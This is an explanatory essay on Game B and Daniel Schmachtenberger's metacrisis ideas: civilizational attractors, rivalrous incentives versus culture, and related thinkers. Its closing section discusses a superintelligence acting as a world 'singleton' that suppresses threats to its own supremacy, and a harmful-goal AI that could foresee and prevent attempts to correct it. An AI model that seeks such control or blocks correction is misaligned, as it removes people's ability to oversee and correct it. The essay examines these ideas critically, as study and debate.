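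By contrast, people can use trust within a group against outsiders. Rutt's own example was forager bands that sang and danced themselves into trances, became more united, and outcompeted the bands that didn't. An army or a criminal gang can be highly coherent too. Better cooperation among members therefore doesn't guarantee that a community will treat strangers well, and may make it more dangerous to them.

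The course also considers "parasitizing" Game A, which means winning at its games and spending the proceeds on Game B. It suggests that communities that avoid ad-funded media might run successful advertising agencies, but admits that this would require people to be "actively cynical" in their work. If an agency paid for the school and the clinic, its most persuasive members would also be hard to overrule, and losing a client would threaten the whole community. The honest garage would bring in money without that conflict.

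### What people have built

There is very little record of actual ProtoBs. In the Denizen interview, Rutt said that many people, especially younger ones, felt they needed to start creating such communities, but neither he nor Hall named one that was already running. Some groups may have tried quietly, since neighbours who share dinners and a school would be easy to overlook and might not use the name. But Rutt's method depends on communities publishing their results, including failures, so that others can learn from them. Without such reports, even a successful ProtoB does little to show that the path works.

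Hall expected many attempts to go wrong. In his view, intentional communities often fail because their founders care more about matching the brochure than about the community's foundations. He suggested starting with things close at hand that are often ignored, such as learning to be a better parent or to behave decently on Twitter. Game B's lack of a creed may be another risk. The anthropologist Richard Sosis found that religious communes in the nineteenth-century United States tended to outlast secular ones. The hope expressed in the course is that "conviviality", the pleasure of eating, singing and celebrating together, will bind Game B communities instead.

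Life Itself's *In Memoriam Jim Rutt* says that Rutt was working on a Game B book "right up to the end" of his life. This may be the same work as the essays his friend described under Rowson's obituary. The friend hoped Rutt's family would release what they could of the unfinished parts, and offered to help edit and illustrate them. Neither the book nor the essays appears to have been published.

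## The proposed redesign of civilization

Rutt wanted many communities to try different rules and compare the results. Schmachtenberger instead starts by asking what any set of rules would have to achieve. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said that Game B first needs an adequate blueprint, because people can't plan how to reach a goal they haven't specified. He has described the parts of that blueprint mostly in interviews.

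### Two bad attractors and a third

An attractor is a state that a system tends to move towards and then stay in, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Civilization Emerging's *In Search of the Third Attractor*, the page for a two-part interview from 2022, describes two attractors that Schmachtenberger considers likely as technology becomes more powerful. One is chaotic breakdown, in which people use that power without coordinating. The other is oppressive control, which governments impose in response. The third attractor is his name for a future that avoids both.

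*Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis* points out that the obvious cure for each of the two dangers leads to the other. Suppose anyone can order the DNA of a dangerous virus by post. A government could prevent an attack by watching everyone who owns laboratory equipment, but whoever ran the surveillance system could also use it against journalists and political opponents. If citizens abolished the system to prevent that abuse, the government would lose its way of preventing an attack.

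Some measures fall between breakdown and control, though. Many companies that make DNA already check orders against lists of dangerous sequences, which they can do without knowing what their customers do at home. The interview page calls breakdown and control only "two of the most likely outcomes", and constitutional governments have avoided both for long periods.

A society can be tolerable without being an attractor. The Consilience Project's *Open Societies Must Evolve With the Information Revolution* warns that an open society decays into oppression or chaos unless its citizens keep working to maintain it. If so, today's democracies resemble a marble balanced on a ridge between two bowls. The third attractor would need institutions that restore it after a bad election or a war. The second may not be an attractor either, since Schmachtenberger himself expects a state with total surveillance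 to fail for lack of innovation.

### Sharing cars instead of owning them

Schmachtenberger told Rutt that he knew of no way to make cooperation more advantageous than cheating "as long as there's private property". He argued that if one person owns something, others can't use it, so people hoard more than they need and sellers profit from keeping things scarce. He contrasted this with supermarket trolleys. The shop has enough for its busiest hour, so nobody brings their own or minds when another customer takes one.

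He would treat cars the same way. He said that if a city shared its vehicles and kept only enough for peak demand and repairs, it would need "something like a 20th" of the present number. If a city has 100,000 private cars and people drive each one for 72 minutes a day, or 5% of the time, then on average 5,000 cars, a twentieth of the total, are moving at once.

But people don't spread their journeys evenly over the day. If 12,000 of the cars are on the road at the busiest moment, and a tenth of a shared fleet of 5,000 is under repair, each working car must carry nearly three of today's journeys at once. So his figure is possible only if strangers also share rides. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, simulated ride-sharing in Lisbon in 2016. When shared taxis and minibuses replaced every car and bus journey and the metro kept running, the city needed about 3% as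 many cars.

A smaller fleet saves less metal than its size suggests. If each private car covers 12,000 kilometres a year and wears out after 200,000, the city buys 6,000 new cars a year. A shared fleet that covers the same total distance also wears out 6,000 cars a year, because each car is driven twenty times as far. Shared rides that cut the distance by a third would reduce this to 4,000, and making the cars last twice as long would then reduce it to 2,000. Schmachtenberger expects better-made cars with replaceable parts, since nobody would profit from selling ones that fail early. The city would also recover a great deal of parking space.

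### What "rivalrous" describes

In economics, a good is rival if one person's use of it denies it to another. A sandwich is rival and a song is not. Schmachtenberger uses "rivalrous" for interests. In a rivalrous relationship, one party's gain is the other's loss. In a non-rivalrous one, it makes no difference to the other, and in an anti-rivalrous one, both do better or worse together. The two meanings often come apart:

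| | Opposed interests | Shared interests |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival good** | Two families bid for one house | A couple buys a house to live in together |
| **Non-rival good** | Two traders hear the same tip about a share | Two neighbouring countries use the same vaccine formula |

The political scientist Steven Weber had already called some goods "anti-rival" in *The Success of Open Source* (2004), because they become more useful as more people use them. A language is one example, and open-source software can be another if its users report faults. Schmachtenberger hopes to make most of the economy work this way. In his example, someone with free transport can get to a music studio, and everybody else then has better music to listen to.

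Food can't be anti-rival in Weber's sense, because two people can't eat the same piece of bread. A society can still prevent most conflict over it. The world's farms supply roughly 3,000 kilocalories per person per day, so a guaranteed ration would give neighbours little reason to compete for food in an ordinary year. If a harvest fed only nine people in ten, neighbours' interests would conflict again.

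Land is less promising, because nobody can produce more of it in a good location. In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), Henry George proposed taxing the value of land itself. If the government shared the proceeds equally, everyone would gain a little when one plot became more valuable, but only one family could live in a given house by the beach.

Schmachtenberger thinks that once everyone had access to the same things, owning them would be boring and people would gain status only from what they created. He doubts that anyone can meaningfully rank Salvador Dalí against M. C. Escher, but in practice collectors rank them by price and museums by how much wall space they give each. A society with many different pursuits can offer more people a chance to excel at something, which is an improvement, but audiences would still have limited time.

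### When everyone shares the gains

Each of the ten firms on the river saves 5 by dumping and bears only 1 of the 10 in harm it causes. If the firms pooled all their gains and losses and divided them equally, one firm's dumping would save the pool 5 and cost it 10. That firm's share of the net loss would be 0.5, so it would treat its waste instead.

But pooling creates another trap. Suppose the staff of one firm could add 5 to the pool by working harder, but the extra effort would leave them worse off by 2. Their firm would receive only 0.5 of that 5, so they would have no selfish reason to work harder. Schmachtenberger answers that people want to create things when they are healthy and have secure access to what they need.

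Israel's kibbutzim, communal settlements that shared income equally for decades, offer some evidence. The economic historian Ran Abramitzky found less shirking than simple theory predicts, but the most skilled and educated members were more likely to leave. Most kibbutzim have since introduced unequal pay.

Software has done better as a commons. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated in 2024 that rewriting the world's widely used open-source software once would cost about $4 billion. They put the cost at $8.8 trillion if the software didn't exist and every firm that uses it had to write its own version. About 5% of the developers produced 96% of that value. A few enthusiasts can supply everyone with software because copying it costs almost nothing. Cooking takes work for every meal, so if only 5% of people were willing to cook, they couldn't feed most of the others.

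In Future Thinkers' *the only way we'll have a future*, Schmachtenberger says he was wrong to want every person's incentives to match the good of everyone else. He now thinks any system of rewards overrides people's own judgement, so better incentives are useful only during a transition. Yet the society he described with Rutt includes an incentive, because people in it do well only when the commonwealth does.

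His design has difficulty with work that nobody enjoys. He told Future Thinkers that if everyone had free access to resources, nobody would do the "dreadful stuff", and the state would have to force people to do it. That seems too strong, since many people do unpleasant work out of duty. But a city needs its sewers cleared every week, so his design depends on machines, a rota people can't easily refuse, or extra pay.

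### Accounts that show the harm

Schmachtenberger also told Future Thinkers that an economy should keep separate accounts for atoms, energy and bits instead of counting them all in the same money. The planet has a fixed supply of accessible metals, so people must reuse them. The sun provides a limited amount of energy each day. Information can be copied almost without limit. Today a dollar buys any of the three, and investors prefer software because it can bring enormous returns without a factory, even though software depends on physical things.

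Strict reuse is hard because small losses add up. If recyclers recover 95% of the metal in a battery each time, less than half is left after fourteen rounds. Even with separate accounts for metal and energy, an engineer choosing between a battery that needs more metal and one that needs more energy still has to decide how much energy a given amount of metal is worth. Governments could set a yearly limit for each resource and let people trade within it, as some already do with fishing quotas, but each account would then have prices again.

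He suggested running shared services on something like a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single owner can alter it. This would replace companies such as Uber, which have their own profits to protect. But a blockchain would preserve a factory's false report about its mercury as well as a true one, so someone would still have to test the water.

### Transparency and surveillance

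Schmachtenberger again uses the small tribe as his model for dealing with harm that people do to one another. He calls its openness healthy surveillance because many people watch many others in order to care for them. He points out that after a mass shooting, neighbours often say they hardly knew the killer. In a tribe, he argues, someone would have noticed him becoming ill and helped.

Villages can also be cruel. Neighbours who notice illness will also notice an unpopular religion or a forbidden love affair, and well-meaning people can still do harm when they think they are saving someone. Mutual watching is also harder at scale. A group of 150 people contains 11,175 pairs, few enough for gossip to cover. In a country of 50 million, nobody can follow everyone, so people need a database and somebody to run it. Whoever controls the search tools can see much more than an ordinary citizen, and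 many-to-many surveillance becomes the one-to-many kind he wants to avoid.

Norway has tried a limited version. Its tax records have long been public, and in 2001 newspapers made them easy to search online. Erlend Bø, Joel Slemrod and Thor Thoresen found that business owners then reported about 3% more income in places where the records had been hard to consult. But Ricardo Perez-Truglia found that the change widened the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians by 29%. Since 2014, people have been able to see who looked them up, and searches have fallen sharply.

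The Norwegian rule discloses who looks up incomes as well as the incomes themselves, which helps keep transparency mutual. A society could also demand more openness from people with more power, by publishing a minister's meetings and a chemical plant's emissions but leaving private messages alone. This would address much of Schmachtenberger's concern about corruption, but it would not reveal three people making a weapon in a garage, and he expects technology to give such small groups catastrophic power. The smaller the group that can do irreparable harm, the more of everyone's private life a transparency system would have to expose to detect it.

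### Society as a body

Schmachtenberger often compares a good society to a body. The heart and lungs don't compete to hoard resources. Bones store calcium for whichever part needs it, and each cell acts on its own, without orders from the brain. He compares a sociopath to a cancer cell, which stops cooperating and gains by it until its neighbours repair or kill it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that a good social system would align what is best for individuals with what is best for the whole.

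Cells in a body cooperate because nearly all of them carry the same genes, and most can pass those genes on only by helping the body reproduce. A liver cell that dies for the body loses almost nothing in evolutionary terms. This reason for cooperating doesn't apply to citizens. Bodies also routinely trigger the death of billions of healthy cells, and after heavy bleeding they restrict blood to the gut and kidneys to save the heart and brain. A government that treated people this way would belong to the second attractor. Even with shared genes and these controls, cooperation between cells sometimes fails, and about one person in five develops cancer.

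The analogy shows what complete alignment would look like, but not how people with different genes, families and beliefs could reach it. It also describes only cooperation within a body, which can make that body better at harming others. A lion's organs, for example, work together to help it kill gazelles.

### Can better coordination become a weapon?

Schmachtenberger has to explain how a peaceful society could survive among violent ones. He wants it to have "strength", the ability not to be beaten, without "power", the ability to beat others. He rules out most new tools because rivals copy them and use them to attack, but he makes an exception for a society whose advantage is that its members trust one another and share true information. He told Future Thinkers that this advantage "cannot be weaponized", because any rival who adopted the method would stop behaving like a rival.

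His own account of history suggests otherwise. He told Rutt that each great change in civilization, from Sumer to the founding of the United States, brought new technology or new ways of coordinating that helped a group defeat outsiders. He therefore wants humanity to coordinate as a whole, with no outgroup. But the first adopters will be a small part of humanity, and everyone else will be an outsider to them.

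His example of a basketball team has the same problem. A player who wants the most valuable player award may shoot when he should pass, which hurts his team. If the players overcame this rivalry, they would win more games, but at the expense of every other team.

The claim is true by definition if "coordination" means that people consider everyone's interests, outsiders included, because nobody can use universal goodwill as a weapon. But adopters can take the useful parts without the goodwill. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete suppliers charged, hoping that buyers would find better deals. Within a year prices had risen by 15 to 20%. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard concluded that the figures had helped the suppliers avoid undercutting one another. Honest, shared information had improved coordination among the sellers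 at their customers' expense.

Some methods are hard to misuse. Air-sampling instruments like those that exposed illegal CFC emissions give no government much of a military advantage if every government can read them. Schmachtenberger's argument requires the same to be true of social trust in general, but trust among soldiers is useful in war, and armies have always valued it.

He also hopes that a better-coordinated society would be safe because it could export solutions that its rivals need. Taiwan is a partial test of this idea, since it makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, which gives China and the United States strong reasons to avoid a war there. But China still claims the island, and Taiwan still maintains an army. Rivals that depend on a society would suffer more from attacking it, but their dependence can also give them a reason to try to control it.

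### Later proposals

The written work since these interviews is more cautious. The Civilization Research Institute recommends that anyone with a plan to improve the world first work out how it will probably fail and cause harm, then redesign it and repeat until the plan holds up. On The Great Simplification in 2024, Schmachtenberger said that the best way to solve a problem is often to remove something, although markets reward people for making something new. Civilization Emerging's *Bend not Break #5* sorts possible responses into a nine-box grid by time frame and category.

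The institute's example of a real success is the campaign against Guinea worm, a parasite that people catch from dirty drinking water. Cases fell from about 3.5 million a year in the mid-1980s to 15 in 2024. The campaign used education, simple filters and hygiene. The institute thinks it helped that no powerful industry profited from the disease, and that is probably right. But the campaign relied on a former American president, the World Health Organization and large charities, so conventional institutions can work very well when nobody powerful opposes them.

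*Open Societies Must Evolve With the Information Revolution* calls the democratic use of information technology "an unsolved problem". It suggests that Facebook's algorithms could promote learning instead of time spent on the site, but doesn't say who would make the company give up the revenue. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which lists the Consilience Project among complementary efforts, proposes reducing the pressure to maximize revenue by limiting what a company's investors can earn. OpenAI adopted such a cap in 2019, at 100 times the investment for its first backers, but abandoned it in 2025 when it needed far more money, so the security of a cap depends on the rules for changing it.

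### Taiwan's experiment

The Consilience Project's essay also points to Taiwan, where volunteers and the government have built tools for public decisions. A community of "civic hackers" called g0v runs one of them, vTaiwan. MIT Technology Review's *The Simple but Ingenious System Taiwan Uses to Crowdsource Its Laws* describes it as a way for policymakers to gain legitimacy through consultation. Participants use software called Polis to submit short statements and vote on other people's. They can't reply to one another, which leaves little room for quarrels. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements supported across the groups.

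Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of Digital Participation* explains that when a proposal on Join, a government platform, gets at least 5,000 supporters, the relevant agencies must give a reasoned response. It cites the example of people using Join to challenge a ban on menstrual cups.

*vTaiwan shows how democracy can be helped by technology* quotes an account in which vTaiwan's organisers counted 26 topics discussed by about 2018, 20 of which had contributed to "decisive government action". The count doesn't show how often officials would have acted anyway. Robbins, in *Let's Stop Calling Taiwan a "Digital Democracy"*, warns that stories about clever tools can make most citizens feel they lack the expertise to take part. Democracy Technologies reports that Taiwan began using Polis in 2023 to ask citizens which AI risks concerned them most, and that Finland tried the software the same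 year.

Tools like Polis are best at revealing agreement that people didn't know they had. Revealing it could be enough in a stag hunt, where the firms lack only trust in one another. In the original river example, Polis might show that all ten firms want clean water, but each would still gain 4 by dumping. Taiwan can act on such an agreement because it has a legislature, courts and police.

Taiwan is also an imperfect test of coordination without an outgroup, because a hostile neighbour gives its citizens a strong reason to work together. The Diplomat's *Confronting Digital Authoritarianism Through Digital Democracy* (2024) cites a dataset of 202 countries, covering 2000 to 2021, in which foreign governments aimed more disinformation at Taiwan than at any other country. The Consilience Project's essay argues that Americans can unite again, but its examples, the struggles against Nazi Germany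 and the Soviet Union, also involve an outside enemy.

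## Incentives or culture as the root cause

Schmachtenberger's redesign mostly changes what people gain by harming one another. Other writers in the circle think culture, education or spiritual life has to change first, because people who still want to own and to win will turn any new system back into the old one. This disagreement matters to anyone deciding whether to fund treaty drafting or teacher training.

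In *The Psychological Drivers of the Metacrisis*, a discussion at Oxford, McGilchrist, Vervaeke and Schmachtenberger (2023) considered whether incentives or culture is the root cause. Schmachtenberger agreed with McGilchrist, a psychiatrist, and Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist, about much of what a wise person would value, but he doubted that wise people would win.

### Why wisdom might lose

His argument about selection extends his plough example to a whole outlook: a civilization that treats people as human resources, nature as raw material and religion as a tool for coordinating people will outgrow its neighbours until they copy it or disappear. The difference in growth needn't be large. If two peoples start out equal and one grows by 1% a year and the other by 2%, the second will be about seven times as large after 200 years.

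He told the other two that promoting wisdom "where it will always lose game-theoretically is not that interesting". He gave Native Americans as an example, saying that their sense of the sacred didn't matter much once colonists arrived with better weapons. European diseases killed far more of them than weapons did, and smallpox didn't depend on the colonists' values. But the argument doesn't rely on this example, since it also applies to a cautious AI company that loses its market to a faster one.

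Competition sometimes rewards restraint. Early Quaker shopkeepers in England charged everyone the same fixed price instead of haggling, and many prospered because customers trusted them. This worked because the people who benefited from their honesty also chose where to shop. But when one of ten firms on a river treats its waste, the benefit goes mostly to its nine rivals. Competition therefore selects mainly against restraint that helps outsiders, which is the kind needed to limit climate change and arms races.

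Selection also affects who holds power. McGilchrist suggested that convincing about 3% of the world's influential people might be enough. Schmachtenberger replied that these people might be the hardest to convince, because the people who reach the top are generally those who are attracted to power and good at getting it.

### Hagens and the superorganism

Hagens offers another structural explanation, which depends less on rivalry. As *Metacrisis* summarises it, fossil fuels gave modern societies a temporary windfall, the "carbon pulse", and standard economics is "energy-blind" because it overlooks how much growth came from that fuel. A barrel of oil contains about 1,700 kilowatt-hours of energy. An engine that turns a third of that energy into motion does about as much work as a labourer in nearly four years.

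When energy is cheap, companies expand, households buy more, and lenders count on future growth to repay their loans. Although nobody plans the combined result, Hagens says the world economy behaves like a "superorganism" that turns as much energy as possible into goods, services and status in the shortest time. He thinks debts and financial expectations have far outgrown the physical economy that must eventually meet them.

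Cooperation alone wouldn't solve this problem. A world government with no rivals could still burn its oil too quickly because people like to travel and keep warm. Hagens's explanation is also partly psychological, since he blames brains that evolved to seek status and immediate rewards.

Britain uses roughly 30% less energy than it did in 2000, although its economy has grown by more than a third. A country can apparently grow while using less energy, but part of Britain's reduction comes from importing goods it once made, and the world's total energy use is still rising.

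### Why better incentives might not last

In *Prefixing the World*, Rowson quotes Robert Pirsig's argument in *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* that if people tear down a factory but keep the way of thinking that produced it, they will build another. Schmachtenberger could argue the reverse, that if every manager changed their thinking but the market stayed the same, the managers would have to rebuild the factory or go bankrupt.

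Rowson's position is subtler than the quotation suggests. Rowson (2021), in *Tasting the Pickle*, distinguishes the climate emergency, which calls for action, and the political and economic crisis, which calls for a new system, from several "flavours" of metacrisis, which raise the question of who will do any of this and how. He looks for the answer in four areas:

- Emotional and social life, where humanity lacks a meaningful global "We".
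- Education, where people have a great deal to learn.
- Knowledge, where political reasoning defeats its own aims.
- Spirit, where people have come to see the world as disenchanted.

According to *Metacrisis*, Rowson uses Ostrom's research to argue that collective action problems have roots in all four. On this view, inner change is one way people escape a trap.

Stein's four crises are easiest to understand as failures in how one generation educates the next. Young people don't learn how to tell what is true (sensemaking), how to run what they inherit (capability), whose authority to accept (legitimacy) or why any of it is worth doing (meaning). A law against dumping mercury needs chemists who can test the water and citizens who accept the inspectors' findings, so the incentive it creates can fail if people haven't been taught to maintain it.

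Education is slow, however. A child who starts school this year probably won't run a ministry for thirty or forty years. More ordinary schooling may not help either, since some of the best-educated people in the world built the first atomic bombs. Stein would presumably answer that their education had neglected wisdom. Bradley and Rivas (2026) suggest in *Towards a Philosophy of Metacrisology* that teachers of environmental subjects should give pupils time for slow thought instead of frightening them with talk of inevitable catastrophe.

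In their 2025 white paper *From Polycrisis to Metacrisis*, Rufus Pollock and Rosie Bell trace the root cause to modernity's beliefs that humans are separate from nature, that people are rational individuals and that material progress will continue. They consider these beliefs more fundamental than collective action problems, and suggest that meditation can help people hold the beliefs less tightly.

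But people without modern beliefs have also destroyed what they depended on. Polynesian settlers reached New Zealand in about 1300 and hunted the moa, a family of giant flightless birds, to extinction within roughly 150 years. Modern beliefs may explain why the damage is now so much greater, though engines and a population of 8 billion also explain much of it. Schmachtenberger said at Oxford that Indigenous scholars he knows trace the earliest wisdom traditions to extinctions like this one, which made people realize they were too powerful to act so foolishly. If they are right, people who survive a disaster can learn restraint from it.

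In *First Principles and First Values* (2024), Marc Gafni, Stein and Ken Wilber, writing as David J. Temple, trace the metacrisis to a "global intimacy disorder", in which people treat one another and nature as instruments instead of as participants in a field of shared value. They think win-lose rivalry depends on this disorder.

In the river example, managers who gave their rivals' losses even half the weight of their own would stop dumping without a fine. But if only a few firms had such managers, investors who close the least profitable firms would close those firms first, so the investors would have to care as well.

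The circle's own behaviour slightly supports Schmachtenberger's side. Nørgaard and colleagues want its schools of thought to combine their ideas, but warn of "unproductive rivalrous dynamics" and arguments over branding among people committed to mutual gain. These groups seek the same readers and donors, and they behave like competitors despite their shared ideals.

### Vervaeke and McGilchrist reply

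At Oxford, Vervaeke answered that people don't always play to win. He described a game in which a person can accept $20 while others get $40, or refuse and leave everyone with nothing. He said people do refuse, because living in a just world matters more to them than the money. In the usual two-player version, called the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. Most people would accept a third of the total, but about half refuse offers below a fifth.

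These refusals change what a selfish person should do. Suppose two players have $60 to divide in whole dollars. If the second player will accept any positive offer, the first does best by offering $1. If the second will refuse anything below $20, the first does best by offering $20. The rules and the money are the same in both cases, so the second player's norm creates the first player's incentive to offer more. Customers who refuse to buy from polluters can likewise give companies a reason to stop polluting, provided the customers can find out who pollutes.

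Vervaeke's main historical example was Christianity. It told people whom Rome treated as nonpersons that they were loved, and it spread through an empire devoted to power and glory. Schmachtenberger replied that the same religion later produced the Inquisition. In his view, people who seek power capture any faith that can move a population, and faiths that avoid power usually lose to those that don't. Vervaeke accepted that this happens but said some changes had lasted, such as the horror people now feel at infanticide.

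The sociologist Rodney Stark argued in *The Rise of Christianity* (1996) that Christians outgrew their pagan neighbours partly because they nursed the sick and didn't abandon unwanted babies. If he was right, their kindness gave them a competitive advantage. However, Christian emperors kept their armies, and disarming would have exposed them to their rivals. The norms that spread mostly strengthened the communities that held them.

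Vervaeke also thinks that people seek power when their lives lack meaning. He cited a 2019 survey in which 80% of people in Britain found their lives meaningless. That figure is hard to reconcile with official statistics from the same year, in which people gave an average rating of nearly 8 out of 10 when asked how worthwhile the things they did were. On The Great Simplification (2025), he said that some needs can only be met by becoming a certain kind of person, but that powerful forces lead people to think they need a car instead of maturity. This supports Schmachtenberger's view too, since carmakers profit from the confusion.

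McGilchrist's explanation is that the brain's left hemisphere attends narrowly to things it can grasp and use, the right takes in the whole, and the modern West has let the left take charge. Applying this to whole societies is an analogy, since only individual brains have hemispheres. Schmachtenberger suggested that the change may have happened because groups good at grasping defeated the others, and McGilchrist said he disagreed with very little of that.

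McGilchrist's best argument, which doesn't depend on his claims about the brain's hemispheres, is that if everyone thinks "if I can get away with it, I should", no society will be able to restrain all the people who want to do wrong. Good norms make enforcement much easier. Suppose inspectors can visit two of the ten firms each year. If all ten would dump their waste when unwatched, each has a one-in-five chance of a visit, so the fine must exceed 20 to deter them. If eight would treat their waste anyway, and the inspectors know which two wouldn't, they can visit both every year, and any fine above 4 is enough.

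The advocates of culture disagree about where to begin. Vervaeke rejected Stein's emphasis on education because he thought existing institutions would absorb any reform of the schools, which is an argument about incentives. Schmachtenberger added that schools are limited as long as they train children for the market. Vervaeke would first build networks of communities that practise meditation and dialogue, among other things, borrowing methods from religion without founding one. McGilchrist would free teachers from bureaucracy, and estimated that about 80% of the management in universities, hospitals and schools could be removed without anyone suffering.

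Schmachtenberger thought these were good ideas for individuals, but asked how they would change the way companies develop AI or the way NATO and Russia deal with each other over Ukraine. Vervaeke found this argument frustrating because it seemed to rule out every example from the past, leaving people to imagine a future without any. Schmachtenberger answered that earlier societies had sometimes used wisdom to restrain power, but had never had to restrain this much of it. He admitted at the end that they had not fully answered the question.

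### Forests and parking tickets

A fairer test would compare people who face similar incentives but have different norms. If they behave differently, norms affect behavior independently of incentives; otherwise, behavior probably depends mostly on incentives.

In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (2010), Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld studied 49 groups in Ethiopia that managed forests under the same programme. In an experiment with real money, they measured the share of each group who were "conditional cooperators", people who contribute more when others do. It ranged from zero to 88%. Groups with a larger share had healthier forests, partly because their members spent more time on patrol. People might also learn to cooperate because their forest is thriving, so the study doesn't fully separate cause from effect.

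In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007), Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel studied a cleaner case in New York. Until late 2002, diplomats at the United Nations could ignore parking fines because they had legal immunity. They left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid in five years. Kuwait's mission averaged nearly 250 a year per diplomat, while the Swedish, Japanese and Canadian missions left none unpaid. Diplomats from countries with more corruption generally had more unpaid tickets. The city then began removing the diplomatic plates from cars with more than three unpaid tickets, and violations fell by about 98%.

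Norms made an enormous difference while diplomats in New York faced no penalty for parking illegally. Once the city introduced one, nearly all of them obeyed the rules without any change in their culture. This favours Schmachtenberger's emphasis on incentives wherever somebody can enforce a rule. But New York could take away the diplomats' plates, and no one has comparable power over a nuclear state. Norms therefore matter most in the conflicts that worry him most. They also have to be far more uniform there, because restraint like that of Sweden's diplomats would help little if even one nuclear state disregarded the norms as Kuwait's diplomats did.

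## Superintelligence as a coordinator, and the objections to it

Nobody can discipline a nuclear state the way New York disciplined diplomats over parking. Some writers hope that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, could do so and end destructive competition by setting or enforcing terms for everyone.

### The case for a gardener

The general idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can stop any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine, or a moral code that people everywhere enforced on one another. Any of these would be able to solve global coordination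 problems.

Bostrom lists four problems that a world of independent powers may be unable to solve: arms races, a race to colonise space that uses up resources everyone could have shared, a decisive technological lead that one group uses against the rest, and evolution towards a future nobody would want. Alexander's rats, which lose their art to competition, are a small-scale example of the fourth.

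In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander concludes that the only way to keep competition from eroding human values is to put a "Gardener" in charge of the universe who optimises for them. He thought Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) showed that this was within reach. He also saw a merit in monarchy, since a king who already holds power doesn't need to sacrifice anything to gain it. But real kings depend on generals and officials who can replace them, so they still compete for support. A superintelligence that ran its own factories and defences would not need that support.

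The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some traps will destroy civilization, or everything people value in it, unless somebody can make all the competitors stop.
2. Human institutions can't do this reliably, because the people in them are competing too.
3. A superintelligence could do it, and no rival would force it to give up its values.
4. People can build one that shares human values and keeps them.
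5. If they don't, somebody will probably build one with other values.

Schmachtenberger can't easily call this proposal naive, because he also believes that multipolar traps threaten civilization and that present institutions can't end them. He disputes whether anyone could build such a machine safely, and whether people should want one even if it worked.

### Builders and their goals

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (Schmachtenberger and Hagens, 2023), Schmachtenberger argued that people develop AI to serve their organisation's goals, so a military laboratory will aim at national security and a public company at profit. Anyone who wanted a superintelligence aligned with "the thriving of all life in perpetuity" would have to hold that goal themselves. He concluded that nobody can safely build increasingly general AI inside capitalism and a system of competing states. His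 example was OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit devoted to safety and became a commercial competitor. He wrongly called it a wholly owned subsidiary of Microsoft, which was a large investor.

Companies with narrow goals often make products that serve other people well. A carmaker that cares only about profit still fits good brakes, because drivers notice bad ones and buy another brand. But buyers mostly test for harm to themselves, and they can do so only if they survive the first mistake. People also could not switch away from a faulty world government the way drivers can switch to another car.

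The objection also assumes that builders can give an AI their own goals. Many alignment researchers fear that nobody knows how to do this reliably, whether the goals are good or bad. Among these pessimists, Schmachtenberger cited Eliezer Yudkowsky at most length, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to work on the problem. If Yudkowsky is right, replacing a greedy company with a well-meaning one won't help until somebody finds a better way to give an AI its goals.

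Schmachtenberger's preferred goal, the thriving of all life, also needs refining, because taken literally it includes parasites such as the Guinea worm. People who accepted the goal would still have to agree on whose thriving comes first, and they already disagree largely about that.

### The market as an optimiser

Schmachtenberger thinks a kind of misaligned superintelligence already exists. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and said that by this definition companies, states and the world economy together form "a general autonomous superintelligence" that runs on human brains and uses computers. The market pays some people to search for new ways to turn the world into dollars and others to exploit those discoveries. Adam Smith described an invisible hand that led selfish traders to serve the common good. Schmachtenberger sees Moloch in the same process once sellers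 can manufacture demand and leave other people to bear the costs.

Comparing markets to a superintelligence explains how a system can do enormous harm although nobody intends any. The comparison is a weaker guide to what a superintelligence would do, because a market can't plan its own defence. Companies lobby against particular laws, but by Olson's reasoning each would rather let the others pay for the lobbying. When governments banned CFCs, the largest producer expected to profit from the replacements. An AI with a harmful goal and superhuman skill might foresee such a ban and prevent it, so past success in regulating markets is weak evidence that people could correct such an AI.

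Schmachtenberger called AI "an accelerant" to every risk in the metacrisis, because people can use it to improve drones, chips, propaganda or almost any other tool. Research that speeds up drug discovery also helps someone looking for a chemical weapon. Greater efficiency can do damage too, because if AI cuts the cost of mining, companies will open mines that would have lost money before.

Hagens linked this to the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that better steam engines led people to burn more coal. He said energy efficiency had risen by 36% since 1990 while energy use had risen by 63%. But the world's population grew by about half over the same period, so energy use per person rose by less than a tenth. These figures don't show how much of the rise in energy use was due to greater efficiency.

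An AI might track every hidden cost and replace the market with a better economic system. Schmachtenberger raised this possibility but rejected it because it would leave a central AI running the world.

### Intelligence and wisdom

Even a well-meaning planner has to give an optimiser a target, and Schmachtenberger thinks any target will leave something out. If the target is GDP, war and addiction can both raise it. If the planner adds equality and carbon emissions, the optimiser can still sacrifice whatever is missing. He defines wisdom as the difference between what would best optimise all known measures and what people should do.

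A small example shows why this gets worse as the optimiser improves. Suppose a coordinator divides 100 units of effort between health, which it measures, and friendship, which it doesn't. The value of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, so the first few units matter most:

| Effort on health | Effort on friendship | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 60 | 40 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
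| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

A machine that pursues health perfectly does the most damage, while a clumsy ministry that leans slightly towards health does almost none. Schmachtenberger illustrated the power of such machines with a DeepMind program that he said taught itself chess by playing a trillion games in three hours. DeepMind reported 44 million games in nine hours, though the program did beat the best existing chess software.

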